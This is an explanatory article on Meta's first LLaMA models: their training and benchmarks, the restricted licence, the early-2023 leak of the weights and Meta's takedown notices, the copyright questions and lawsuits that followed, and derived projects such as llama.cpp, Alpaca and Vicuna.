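# Meta's first LLaMA model: the February 2023 release, the leak of its weights and the models built on it

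## What LLaMA was and the terms on which Meta released it

LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI, is a family of four language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting what comes next and adding it. *Mark Zuckerberg responds to the ChatGPT A.I. race* (Wagner and Bass, 2023) reported that day that Meta had not yet built LLaMA into any of its products. Meta offered the model files to researchers, on condition that they applied for access and used them only for noncommercial work. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and within weeks hobbyists and university groups were running LLaMA on laptops and turning it into chatbots. People still disagree about whether the release was a mistake, and much of that disagreement concerns what Meta released and on what terms.

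### Weights, tokens and base models

A language model consists mostly of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the program combines with its input to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Researchers measure a model's size by its number of weights, so a "7B" model has about seven billion. In training, a computer runs the model over a huge body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more probable. Training adjusted LLaMA's weights once for every four million tokens, or roughly 250,000 times for the smallest model.

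A trained model's weights are a file. Anyone who has that file can run the model on their own hardware without the maker knowing, and can also alter it.

A model fresh from this process is called a base model. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow requests, but Meta released LLaMA as a base model, which is awkward to use because it continues text rather than answering. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. The help page for LLaMA's code soon had an entry headed "Generations are bad!" Meta's researchers got the 65B model to write a recommendation letter for a job feeding dragons by writing an opening line that announced the letter, which the model then continued. To make a base model follow requests, developers use fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller set of examples. If the examples are requests paired with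 good answers, the process is called instruction tuning.

In early 2023 nobody outside the big laboratories could get the files of the strongest models. OpenAI let people use GPT-3 and ChatGPT through its own servers, where it could refuse requests or cut off a customer. Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla were not public at all. The open alternatives, which included Meta's own OPT, the BLOOM model from the BigScience project and the company Hugging Face, and GPT-NeoX from the volunteer group EleutherAI, were a good deal weaker. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) judged in *LLaMA*, the paper Meta published with the models, that no open model could compete with Chinchilla or even with the mid-sized version of PaLM. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects on which guessing earns about 25%, they reported scores of 33.6% for GPT-NeoX and 26.1% for the 30B version of OPT, against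 67.5% for Chinchilla.

### Small models, long training

The four LLaMA models differ in size and in how much text Meta trained them on. In this table, the ratio of tokens to parameters is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | GPU-hours | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 82,432 | 35.1 |
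| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 135,168 | 46.9 |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 530,432 | 57.8 |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 1,022,362 | 63.4 |

The main design decision was the ratio of training tokens to parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, the DeepMind team behind Chinchilla, had worked out how to divide a fixed training budget between a bigger model and more text. Their result works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, or 134 billion tokens for the 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Meta used a trillion, more than seven times as many, and Touvron and colleagues found that the model was still improving when training ended.

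By the Chinchilla rule this is wasteful, since the same computing power could have trained a larger, better model. But the rule counts only the cost of training, which a developer pays once. The developer also pays to run the model every time somebody uses it, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta therefore trained its smaller models on far more text than the rule recommends, to make them perform well for their size. The 65B model stayed close to the rule, which would give it 1.3 trillion tokens; it got 1.4 trillion. The smaller models needed less hardware to run. The 13B model ran on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU) of a type that was already several years old, whereas Meta's code split the 65B model across eight.

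Meta's figures for the training run are consistent with one another. It trained the 65B model on 2,048 GPUs, each processing about 380 tokens per second, or about 778,000 for the whole cluster. At that rate, 1.4 trillion tokens take 1.8 million seconds, or just under 21 days. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Meta open sources LMs competitive with Chinchilla, PaLM* estimated the cost at two to four million dollars, assuming two to four dollars per GPU-hour. The whole project cost more, since Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the family took 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the four final runs used only 777.

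Anybody could download the text LLaMA was trained on. Web pages from the archive Common Crawl made up 67% of it, and C4, a separately cleaned collection from the same archive, another 15%. Code from GitHub, books, and Wikipedia in 20 languages contributed 4.5% each, scientific preprints 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. To filter the Common Crawl pages, the team trained a simple classifier to distinguish pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages, and discarded those that did not resemble references. The model was trained on most of the text once, and on Wikipedia and the books about twice.

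Touvron and colleagues stress that this choice of data made LLaMA "compatible with open-sourcing", unlike rival models trained on private or undocumented collections. But being able to download a text doesn't give someone the right to copy it, and some of the books came from Books3, a collection that later became part of a copyright dispute.

### How good it was in February 2023

The result that drew most attention was that the 13B model beat GPT-3, which is more than ten times its size at 175 billion parameters, on most of the benchmarks for which Touvron and colleagues had figures for both. The 13B model scored higher on five of seven tests of common-sense reasoning, sometimes only just (79.2 against 78.9 on one of them), and slightly lower on the other two. On MMLU it scored 46.9 to GPT-3's 43.9. This was the original GPT-3 of 2020, not the newer models that OpenAI was selling by then,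 so the comparison somewhat favours LLaMA.

The 65B model performed about as well as the best models Google and DeepMind had described in print. It beat Chinchilla on nearly all the common-sense tests but scored lower on MMLU, with 63.4 against 67.5 for Chinchilla and 69.3 for PaLM, which has more than eight times as many parameters. Touvron and colleagues suspected that the MMLU scores were lower because their training data included only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the rival models had up to two terabytes of books alone.

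Meta's researchers then briefly instruction-tuned the 65B model, in a single experiment that they describe as not the focus of the paper. Its MMLU score rose to 68.9, still well behind the 77.4 of OpenAI's code-davinci-002. The experiment was probably the paper's most informative part about what outsiders might do with the weights, because a very small amount of extra training made the model noticeably more capable and better at following instructions.

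Some people doubted LLaMA's benchmark results. One participant in the LessWrong thread recalled that Meta's OPT-175B had also looked good on benchmarks, but that people who used it had found it much worse than GPT-3. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that LLaMA would also disappoint in practice. Others in the thread expected researchers to use it heavily.

### What Meta tested for safety

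Touvron and colleagues tested the models for toxic language, social bias and truthfulness. For toxicity, they had each model continue about 100,000 prompts, and an automatic service scored the output from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The largest model, 65B, averaged 0.128 and the 7B model 0.106. Oddly, when the prompt asked for a polite, respectful and unbiased continuation, the 7B model's score fell to 0.081 but the 65B model's rose to 0.141.

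The main bias test measures how often the model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a paired sentence without the stereotype. A model with no preference would score 50. LLaMA 65B scored 66.6, slightly better than GPT-3's 67.2, with its worst results on sexual orientation (81.0) and religion (79.0). A separate test of pronouns showed that the model relied on assumptions about which jobs men and women do. Its accuracy dropped when "he" or "his" referred to someone in a mostly female occupation, or "she" to someone in a mostly male one. On a set of questions designed to draw false answers, the 65B model answered 57% truthfully, about twice GPT-3's 28%. The team thought the model would probably still make things up.

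These tests all concern what the model produces for a more or less ordinary user. Neither the paper nor Meta's *LLaMA Model Card*, the fact sheet that went with the release, reports any test of what someone with bad intentions could get from it, such as phishing emails, malware or information about weapons. Neither mentions outside testers assigned to attack the model. Nor did Meta report what harmful abilities fine-tuning might bring out, although it had just shown how readily fine-tuning changed the model. Some of this testing may have seemed pointless for a base model, which has not been trained to refuse requests and will continue almost any text. The 65B model also solved only 23.7% of a set of short programming problems on the first try, which suggests it would be poor at writing malware, but that is an inference from a coding benchmark, and Meta could have tested it directly.

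Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that their evaluations "are not sufficient to fully understand the risks associated with these models." In the model card, Meta warned against building applications on LLaMA without further work on its risks and noted that it had not trained the model with human feedback. The only safeguard listed on the card was filtering web pages by their similarity to Wikipedia's references. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), calling the details of testing "sparse" compared with what OpenAI had published about GPT-4. That description was fair, judging by the paper and the model card.

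### The application form and the licence

*Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta's blog post announcing the models, opens by saying that the company is "publicly releasing" them. It later says that Meta will grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industry research laboratories. Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions in Meta's *LLaMA* code repository, those who were approved received an email with personal links for downloading the weights.

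Meta made the paper and the code public, but not the weights. Releasing the code caused confusion about the licence. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, posted that Meta was releasing all the models to the research community "under a GPL v3 license", according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The GPL is an open-source licence that lets anyone run, change and distribute a program, even commercially, as long as they distribute it under the same terms. But it covered only the inference code, which loads the weights and produces text, and is of little use without them. A copy of that repository, which Ecosyste.ms' *Inference code for LLaMA models* lists under the GPL, takes up about 35 kilobytes. The 65B model's weights, at two bytes each, take up some 130 gigabytes.

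Meta released the weights under its own *LLaMA License Agreement*, which allowed recipients to use the models "solely for your non-commercial research purposes". It prohibited commercial or production use, military and nuclear purposes, surveillance (including research on surveillance), the processing of biometric data, and anything illegal or in breach of other people's rights. These limits also applied to modified versions of LLaMA and to text it generated, so a company could not use LLaMA's output to train its own product. Any breach ended the licence automatically, and Meta could also end it at will by giving notice. The licence did not name spam or disinformation, the misuses that people worried about most at the time, and prohibited them only where they were commercial or illegal.

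Meta's agreement let recipients "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for their noncommercial research, and it set out the notice that had to accompany any copies. Permission to distribute is odd in a gated release. The agreement also made all these permissions personal and barred recipients from sublicensing them, so it is not obvious from the text what a colleague who received a copy could lawfully do with it.

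Meta said in its announcement that few researchers could afford to train a large model, which limited research into why such models produce bias, abuse and falsehoods, and that sharing LLaMA would let more of them study the problem. It made the licence noncommercial "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". When someone asked about the request form, LeCun replied that people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a model available to everyone. That model was Galactica, designed for scientific writing, which Meta opened to the public in November 2022. Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days of outrage over its confident errors.

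People inside Meta had also disagreed about an open release. The New York Times (2023) reported that the legal and policy teams resisted it, fearing that people with bad intentions might get the technology and Meta would be blamed. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Mark Zuckerberg that it could draw the attention of regulators. LeCun favored openness, arguing that outside developers would improve Meta's technology faster than Meta could alone. Requiring researchers to apply for access looks like a compromise between these positions, though nobody at Meta seems to have publicly described it that way.

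Meta had used this arrangement before. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) announced the earlier model in almost the same words, including the same sentence about integrity and misuse. For OPT-175B, Meta also explained how it chose among applicants. It gave priority to those with earlier publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan, and staff checked each form by hand. By late July 2022, nearly three months in, it had received more than 4,500 requests and granted access to 668 entities (Meta, 2022).

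Meta later reported on its *Llama 2* page that it had received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA. The New York Times reported that the company released the model to 4,000 researchers. It is unclear how carefully Meta vetted them; in their letter, the senators asked for both the number of researchers and the selection criteria. Each approved applicant could download complete, working weights, and anyone with a copy of those files could run the model just as well without having applied.

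## How the weights leaked and what Meta could do about it

In early March 2023, a 4chan user posted a torrent of the weights that Meta had been sending to approved applicants through personal links. The torrent let anyone download the files from people who already had them.

### From one link to thousands of copies

According to Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023), a user called "llamanon" posted the torrent in a running thread about chatbots on 4chan's technology board at about 9:45 p.m. IST on a Thursday, which must be 2 March. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* dated the post to 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dated it to Friday, the same day. If IST means Indian Standard Time, it was still Thursday morning in New York, so time zones don't explain the difference. The American reporters may have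 used the date the link spread.

Reports also disagree about what the first torrent held. Tech Newsday lists two of the four models, 7B and 65B. *Runaway LLaMA*, a newsletter item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the contents as "the entire package", but it credits The Verge, whose reporter wrote only of a torrent "of the system". Tech Newsday's more specific account is probably right, especially since it also describes a later post offering other weights.

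That later post was a pull request, a proposed change to a software project that its owners can accept or refuse. Somebody had already opened one on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, asking the company to add the torrent link. Analytics India Magazine, in *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan*, interpreted the earlier request as a joke mocking the application process.

The leaked files were genuine. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared them with the ones Meta distributed and told The Verge that they matched, though the article doesn't describe his method. Other researchers who had downloaded the torrent also thought it was real.

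Shawn Presser, an independent researcher, found further evidence by accident. He told the story to The Verge on 6 March and posted the transcript on GitHub as shawwn. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he got impatient and started looking through the files that had already arrived. One contained a working download link, apparently the one Meta had sent to the leaker, who had left it in by mistake. Presser used it to download the weights straight from Meta at 220 megabytes per second. At two bytes per weight, all four models come to about 235 gigabytes, which would take 18 minutes at that speed. That fits with his recollection that he was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour.

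Presser publicized the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He then began putting the files back online. Cost is the usual obstacle to sharing a large model, because cloud companies charge for each gigabyte that leaves their servers, and the bill for a popular model can run to thousands of dollars. But Cloudflare had launched a storage service without that charge. Within ninety minutes Presser had copied the files there and changed his download script to use the new copy. His announcement got more than 140,000 views. He assumed that thousands of people then downloaded the model, but he had no count.

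Many of the first people to try LLaMA thought it was bad. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's code. One setting, temperature, controls how often the program picks an unlikely next token. Presser thought Meta's default of 0.8 was too high and the lack of any penalty for repetition made the model repeat itself. After changing those settings, he found it close to GPT-3. He based this on a couple of hours of text about Star Trek, in which most of the details were correct.

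Who leaked the weights is still not publicly known. Presser didn't think it was a Meta employee. He reasoned that Meta had approved the leaker's application and generated a link for that person, so the company could search its list for the link in the torrent. He was guessing at how Meta's system worked, but the personal links make it a good guess. A match would only have led Meta to an application form, though, and the form may not have revealed much. The Decoder pointed to many Reddit comments saying that Meta had granted access without much questioning. Meta refused to answer The Verge's questions about the source of the leak, and it doesn't appear to have named anyone since.

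### Takedown notices

Meta's public response was mild. In a statement to Vice for its article *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but stood by the release strategy. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that Meta also said it would keep sharing its research openly.

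Meta asked websites to remove copies of the weights. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, posted a notice that Meta had asked for a user's LLaMA repository to be taken down, and he warned people not to upload the weights. Vice reported that the repository was on GitHub, but it was more likely on Hugging Face. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that copies had appeared on both sites.

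These requests relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that protects a website from liability for what its users upload if it removes infringing material when the copyright owner complains. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains the procedure. Hosts have good reason to comply without first checking whether a complaint is correct, because they risk losing this protection if they ignore it and risk little by complying.

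The best-documented request came on 20 March, when a contractor, OpSec Online, wrote to GitHub on Meta's behalf about Presser's repository, "llama-dl". In the notice, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to cut off access to the material and take "appropriate actions" against the account holder. The contractor said it had reviewed a representative number of the repository's forks (copies made by other GitHub users) and believed that all or most infringed in the same way. GitHub accepts such a statement when there are more than a hundred repositories, and it applied the notice to all 403, including the original.

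The takedown came more than two weeks after the torrent appeared, and it removed very little of what had leaked. Presser's script downloaded the weights from Cloudflare, so removing the script made them harder to find but didn't delete them.

Meta could not shut down the torrent because there was no central server to which it could send a notice. A torrent file is a small index of a much larger set of files. It lists the pieces the files are cut into and lets a downloader's computer find others that have those pieces. It also gives a digital fingerprint for each piece, so people can check that their copy is identical to the original. The computers exchange pieces directly, and most people pass some on while they are still downloading. A website can delete the link, but the link is a line of text that anyone can post again, and the download keeps working as long as the people connected have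 every piece between them. Meta could have gone after individual uploaders, but not after every copy on a private hard drive.

### Does copyright protect weights?

Copyright mattered because most of the people who now had LLaMA had never accepted Meta's licence, a contract that bound only the applicants who agreed to it. Meta could enforce copyright without such an agreement, including against someone who found the files on 4chan, but copyright may not cover model weights.

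Meta argued that GitHub should stop Presser's distribution of LLaMA because Meta owned the copyright in LLaMA and had not authorised the distribution. This argument depends on copyright protecting LLaMA, and Meta gave no reason to think it does. The contractor simply described LLaMA as content in which Meta is "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights". A takedown notice doesn't have to contain a legal argument, but the work does have to be one that copyright covers, and GitHub warns in its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* that facts and data generally aren't. Copyright does protect Meta's inference code, but Meta couldn't rely on that because it had already published the code under an open-source licence.

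A user whose material GitHub has removed can reply with a counter-notice. GitHub then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the copyright owner goes to court, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. Someone posted a draft counter-notice for llama-dl on GitHub, dated 31 March 2023, with the sender's name and address still blank. A chatbot probably wrote it, because above the draft is an instruction to write a counter-notice arguing that networks trained on public data can't be copyrighted. The draft's four arguments vary widely in quality.

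It is a mistake to say that most of LLaMA's training data was in the public domain, because text that anyone can read may still be under copyright. Most web pages are, and so were many of the books. Even if all the data had been free to use, that would not by itself rule out copyright in the weights, since people can hold copyright in new works they make from old material.

Another argument is that a neural network consists of facts and ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. It has some merit, since much of what LLaMA learned in training is general knowledge about language and the world. But models can also reproduce passages of their training text, which are somebody's expression.

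The draft also invokes the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect an expression when there is practically no other way to express the same idea. The doctrine fits weights poorly, because if Meta had trained LLaMA again from a different random starting point, it would have got different numbers and very likely a model about as good.

The strongest of the four arguments is that weights are functional. Copyright law excludes systems and methods of operation, and weights are numbers that make a program work and that nobody reads for their expression.

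Probably the strongest objection to copyright in the weights is that no person wrote them. US copyright requires a human author, which is why text or pictures made entirely by AI generally get no protection. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) compare a developer who trains a model with a user who writes a prompt. The developer doesn't choose the numbers that make up the weights, just as the user doesn't choose the words of the output. Henderson and Lemley argue that the developer's influence on the result is at least as indirect as the user's, so weights may well fall outside copyright too.

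Copyright does protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though a machine produces it and hardly anyone can read it. One could argue that it protects weights too, since people who download a model copy it exactly, just as they would copy a program. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is mostly a translation of something a programmer wrote, and that weights have no such human-written original.

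Meta's researchers chose how much Wikipedia and computer code to include, which web pages to discard, and how large the models should be. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats it as an open question whether choices like these are enough to make the developer an author of the weights. The same paper explores the idea that weights are a compressed version of the training text, or a new work derived from it. That theory would be awkward for Meta to rely on, because the copyrights in the training text, which Meta didn't own, might then extend to the weights.

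No court seems to have decided whether model weights can be copyrighted. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) reports no settled precedent and describes copyright in weights as unlikely. If that is right, Meta's notices had no legal basis where they concerned the weights. Meta would have had few other options against strangers, since Henderson and Lemley also doubt that computer-crime law or state contract law would much help a developer enforce its terms. A contract claim against the leaker would have been more straightforward, if Meta knew who it was.

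The dispute over llama-dl could have tested the question, but Meta apparently took no further legal action. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider article, reported that the affected user did file a counter-notice, arguing that the material didn't qualify for copyright, and that GitHub restored it. It is unclear whether the user sent the four arguments above. GitHub automatically restores material after a counter-notice if the other side doesn't sue, so the restoration wasn't a finding that Presser was right.

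### Books3 and the authors' lawsuit

In 2020, while helping to start EleutherAI, Presser had made Books3, a dataset of books that he scraped from Bibliotik, a pirate library. Meta later admitted in court that it had used "portions of Books3" to train Llama, according to a report that Copyhype (2024) quoted. So Meta was claiming copyright in a model that it had trained partly on pirated books, and several commentators pointed out the irony. Legally, though, whether Meta was allowed to copy the books is a separate question from whether anyone can own the weights.

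Authors including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman sued Meta in July 2023. They objected to the copying of their books for training and also claimed that LLaMA itself was a "derivative work" of those books (Knowing Machines, *Kadrey v. Meta*). Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the derivative-work theory in November 2023 as "nonsensical", because nobody could understand the models as an adaptation of any of the authors' books (quoted in Willison, 2023). His ruling counts against treating LLaMA's weights as a derivative of the training text, but it doesn't settle whether Meta has a copyright of its own. He also dismissed most of the other claims, though the authors could file some of them again, according to Meta's law firm, Cooley (2023). Meta had not asked him to dismiss the claim about copying books for training.

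That claim depended on fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), signed on 25 June 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He considered the purpose of training a language model so different from that of the books that the authors needed to win decisively on market harm (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*), but they hadn't produced enough evidence of it. Meta also won on a remaining DMCA claim that same week.

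Meta's victory covered only thirteen authors and the evidence they had put forward. Chhabria wrote that it didn't establish that Meta's training was lawful, as Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* reported. He also described an argument that might well have beaten Meta. The argument, which Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) calls "market dilution", is that a model can flood the market with competing books and so hurt an author's sales without copying a line. Other plaintiffs can still try it, and publishers have kept suing. Cognella (2026) filed a complaint over Llama in May 2026.

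The ruling also left open how Meta had obtained the books. Meta had considered licensing them, found this harder than expected, and downloaded copies from pirate libraries by torrent, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Because people who download a torrent usually also upload pieces of it, the authors say that Meta distributed their books too. In March 2026 Chhabria reluctantly let them add a claim that Meta had thereby helped others to infringe, as AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Fourth Amended Complaint* (2026) recounts. He did so partly because other authors might otherwise lose the chance to bring that claim later, according to Daily Journal's *Judge allows Meta to amend copyright claim but has biting criticism*. The authors' next brief is due on 11 December 2026, and the judge will hear both sides on 25 February 2027, according to the timetable in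 AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

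## Alpaca, Vicuna and the other models built on LLaMA

### Fitting LLaMA onto a laptop

People who had LLaMA's weights also needed a computer powerful enough to run them. Stella Biderman, the director of EleutherAI, told The Verge after the leak that computing power would be the "number one constraint", because most people didn't own hardware that could run the largest version. That was true of the files as Meta distributed them. Two days later, on 10 March 2023, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest model on a MacBook without a separate graphics card. He wrote in its instructions, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, that he had put it together in an evening and had "no idea if it works correctly".

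The program relied on quantisation, storing each weight in fewer bits. Meta's files use 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, enough to distinguish about 65,000 values. Four bits can distinguish only 16, so the program rounded each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. The two middle columns of this table are calculated by simple multiplication, and the last gives the file sizes the project listed.

| Model | At 16 bits per weight | At exactly 4 bits | llama.cpp's 4-bit file |
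|---|---|---|---|
| 7B (6.7 billion) | 13.4 GB | 3.4 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 13B (13.0 billion) | 26 GB | 6.5 GB | 7.8 GB |
| 33B (32.5 billion) | 65 GB | 16 GB | 19.5 GB |
| 65B (65.2 billion) | 130 GB | 33 GB | 38.5 GB |

The real files are larger because llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks and stores a scaling factor with each one, which brings the average to between 4.5 and 5 bits per weight. It needs the scaling factors because some groups of weights have much larger values than others, so the same 16 levels wouldn't suit every part of the model.

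At these sizes the 7B model fitted into the memory of an ordinary laptop. Gerganov thought the 65B model should run on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory, though the first version of the program could load only the 7B. In the sample run, the 7B model produced about 16 tokens per second. Asked to continue a sentence about building a website in ten simple steps, it wrote ten reasonable steps and then kept repeating that "a website is known as a website when it is hosted".

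Gerganov didn't know at first how much the rounding hurt the model. By June, contributors to llama.cpp had measured the effect using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Rounding to 4 bits raised the 7B model's perplexity from 5.91 to 6.16, and the 13B model's from 5.25 to 5.39. The rounded 13B model still predicted text better than the full-precision 7B, and its file was about half the size, so people with limited memory were better off running a larger model at lower precision.

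Others quickly got the program running on smaller machines. *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (Willison, 2023) records that Artem Andreenko had the 7B model working on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, on 11 March. It took ten seconds per token, too slow for almost any use. Two days later someone ran it on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token, and by the next day an older Pixel 5 was producing one token per second.

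The program was written for LLaMA but now runs models from many other developers. When Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face in February 2026, Willison credited the program's original release with making it possible to run a language model on consumer hardware. Biderman's point still held for the largest model, since few people had a laptop with 64 GB of memory.

### Alpaca

People could now run LLaMA at home, but it still continued a prompt instead of answering it. On 13 March, *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023), showed how to change that for less than $600.

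Instruction tuning needs thousands of examples, and paying people to write them is expensive, so the Stanford group had a model write them. The group started with 175 tasks that people had written for an earlier project called Self-Instruct. One asked for an explanation of the idiom "black sheep", and another for a haiku about summer. For each batch, a script wrote a prompt that asked for a list of 20 varied tasks and began the list with three of the 175, picked at random. text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed requests well, then continued the list with new tasks and answers. Repeating this produced 52,000 different examples for under $500.

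The group then fine-tuned the 7B model on those examples. This took three hours on eight GPUs, about 0.03% of the GPU-hours Meta had used to train the base model, and cost less than $100.

The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With only 179 comparisons, a true win rate anywhere from about 43% to 58% would fit the result. The test was also limited to single requests, many of them everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts. Taori and colleagues were surprised by the score and acknowledged that the evaluation was limited. They had noticed that Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003 did. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which had lost that status decades earlier.

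The group also put a public demonstration of Alpaca online. It used an OpenAI service to filter harmful content and added a statistical watermark to the output, so that others could sometimes recognise text from Alpaca. The group later took the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". Because it had published its examples and training recipe, anyone with the 7B weights and $100 could still fine-tune their own version and run it without the filter.

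The group prohibited commercial use because Meta's licence required it, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models to develop competitors, and the group hadn't built adequate safety measures.

### Vicuna and "90%" of ChatGPT

By then people were posting their ChatGPT conversations on a website called ShareGPT, which gave developers examples they didn't have to pay OpenAI to generate. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), published on 30 March, describes how a team from Berkeley, Stanford and three other institutions fine-tuned LLaMA on about 70,000 of these conversations.

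The team adapted Stanford's code to train Vicuna on conversations with several turns, in stretches of up to 2,048 tokens, whereas Alpaca had learned from single exchanges of up to 512 tokens. The adapted code adjusted the weights to match only the chatbot's side of each conversation. Training took a day on eight GPUs. The 13B version would have cost about $1,000 to train at normal prices, but the team cut this to $300 by renting spare machines that the cloud company could take back at any moment.

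Vicuna became famous for the claim that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Its developers wrote 80 questions with GPT-4's help, ten in each of eight categories, and collected answers from several chatbots. They then showed GPT-4 two answers at a time and asked it to score each out of 10. In the comparison with ChatGPT, Vicuna's scores totaled 638, which is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal or better on 45% of the questions.

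Vicuna's 92% score doesn't mean it had 92% of ChatGPT's ability. The untuned 13B LLaMA, which often failed to follow instructions, got 513 points when GPT-4 compared it with Vicuna. By the same arithmetic, that would be about 74% of ChatGPT's quality. The scores also depended on the opponent, since Vicuna got 704 points against Alpaca but only 638 against ChatGPT. LMSYS also found that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code, and knew that Vicuna was weak in both. A footnote to the LMSYS headline called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", but the percentage spread much more widely than this caveat.

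### Which models needed the leak

Alpaca probably wasn't built on leaked weights. Taori and colleagues do not explain how they got the weights, but a university laboratory was the kind of applicant Meta wanted. They also thanked Meta for releasing the models, followed its licence, and asked the company for guidance before publishing any weights of their own, which would be odd if they had used a leaked copy. The same reasoning applies, a little less strongly, to the universities behind Vicuna.

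Both teams had a problem sharing their models, because a fine-tuned LLaMA is still mostly LLaMA. The Vicuna team therefore published only the differences between its weights and LLaMA's. If a weight was 0.50 in LLaMA and 0.52 in Vicuna, the team's file contained 0.02. The file is useless alone, but someone who has LLaMA can add the two together to get Vicuna. The team wrote in its code repository, FastChat, that it did this "to comply with the LLaMA model license". Stanford released Alpaca in the same form, as tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* describes.

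Publishing only the differences from LLaMA's weights kept the teams from distributing Meta's model, but the differences could be added just as well to a leaked copy. A later version of Vicuna was released as complete weights, according to the European Open Source AI Index.

Most early users of Gerganov's llama.cpp very likely had leaked copies of the weights, though nobody seems to have counted. The program came without weights, and by June the project was directing users to Meta's application form and threatening to delete any link to a download. But the form was for researchers, and a hobbyist who wanted a chatbot on a laptop had no obvious claim to be one. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison directly connected the torrent with the "thousands of hackers" he imagined trying the model at home.

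*Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) made public a memo in which a Google engineer wrote that much of the new work was "happening on top of the leaked model weights from Meta". He thought individuals could ignore the licence because suing them one by one was impractical.

The leak probably did less to make the best-known training recipes possible than to increase the number of people who could use them. Without it, Stanford could still have published Alpaca's examples, but far fewer people would have had a model to train on them. By June, llama.cpp supported about ten models descended from LLaMA. They included Vigogne, a French version; several Chinese versions; Koala, a chatbot from Berkeley; and GPT4All, from the company Nomic, which also gathered other people's models in one place.

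All of these models formally inherited Meta's ban on commercial use. One way to avoid the ban was to reproduce LLaMA from scratch. In April 2023 the company Together and several research groups released RedPajama, a collection of about 1.2 trillion tokens that they assembled by following the description of the training data in Meta's paper. Meta's license would not apply to a model trained on this data, but its developers would have to pay for the full training run, an expense the developers of Alpaca and Vicuna had avoided by starting from LLaMA's weights.

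### Were open models catching up cheaply?

The Google memo cited these projects as evidence that the big companies were losing. Fortune (2023) reported that Luke Sernau wrote it and published it inside Google in early April. The version that leaked in May lists an event of 15 April, so either he updated the memo or Fortune's date is slightly early.

Sernau argued that outsiders were doing with $100 and 13 billion parameters what Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He believed the best open models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" and that customers wouldn't pay for a restricted product when a free one was about as good. He saw Meta as the one clear winner, because thousands of people were improving a design that it could use directly in its own products.

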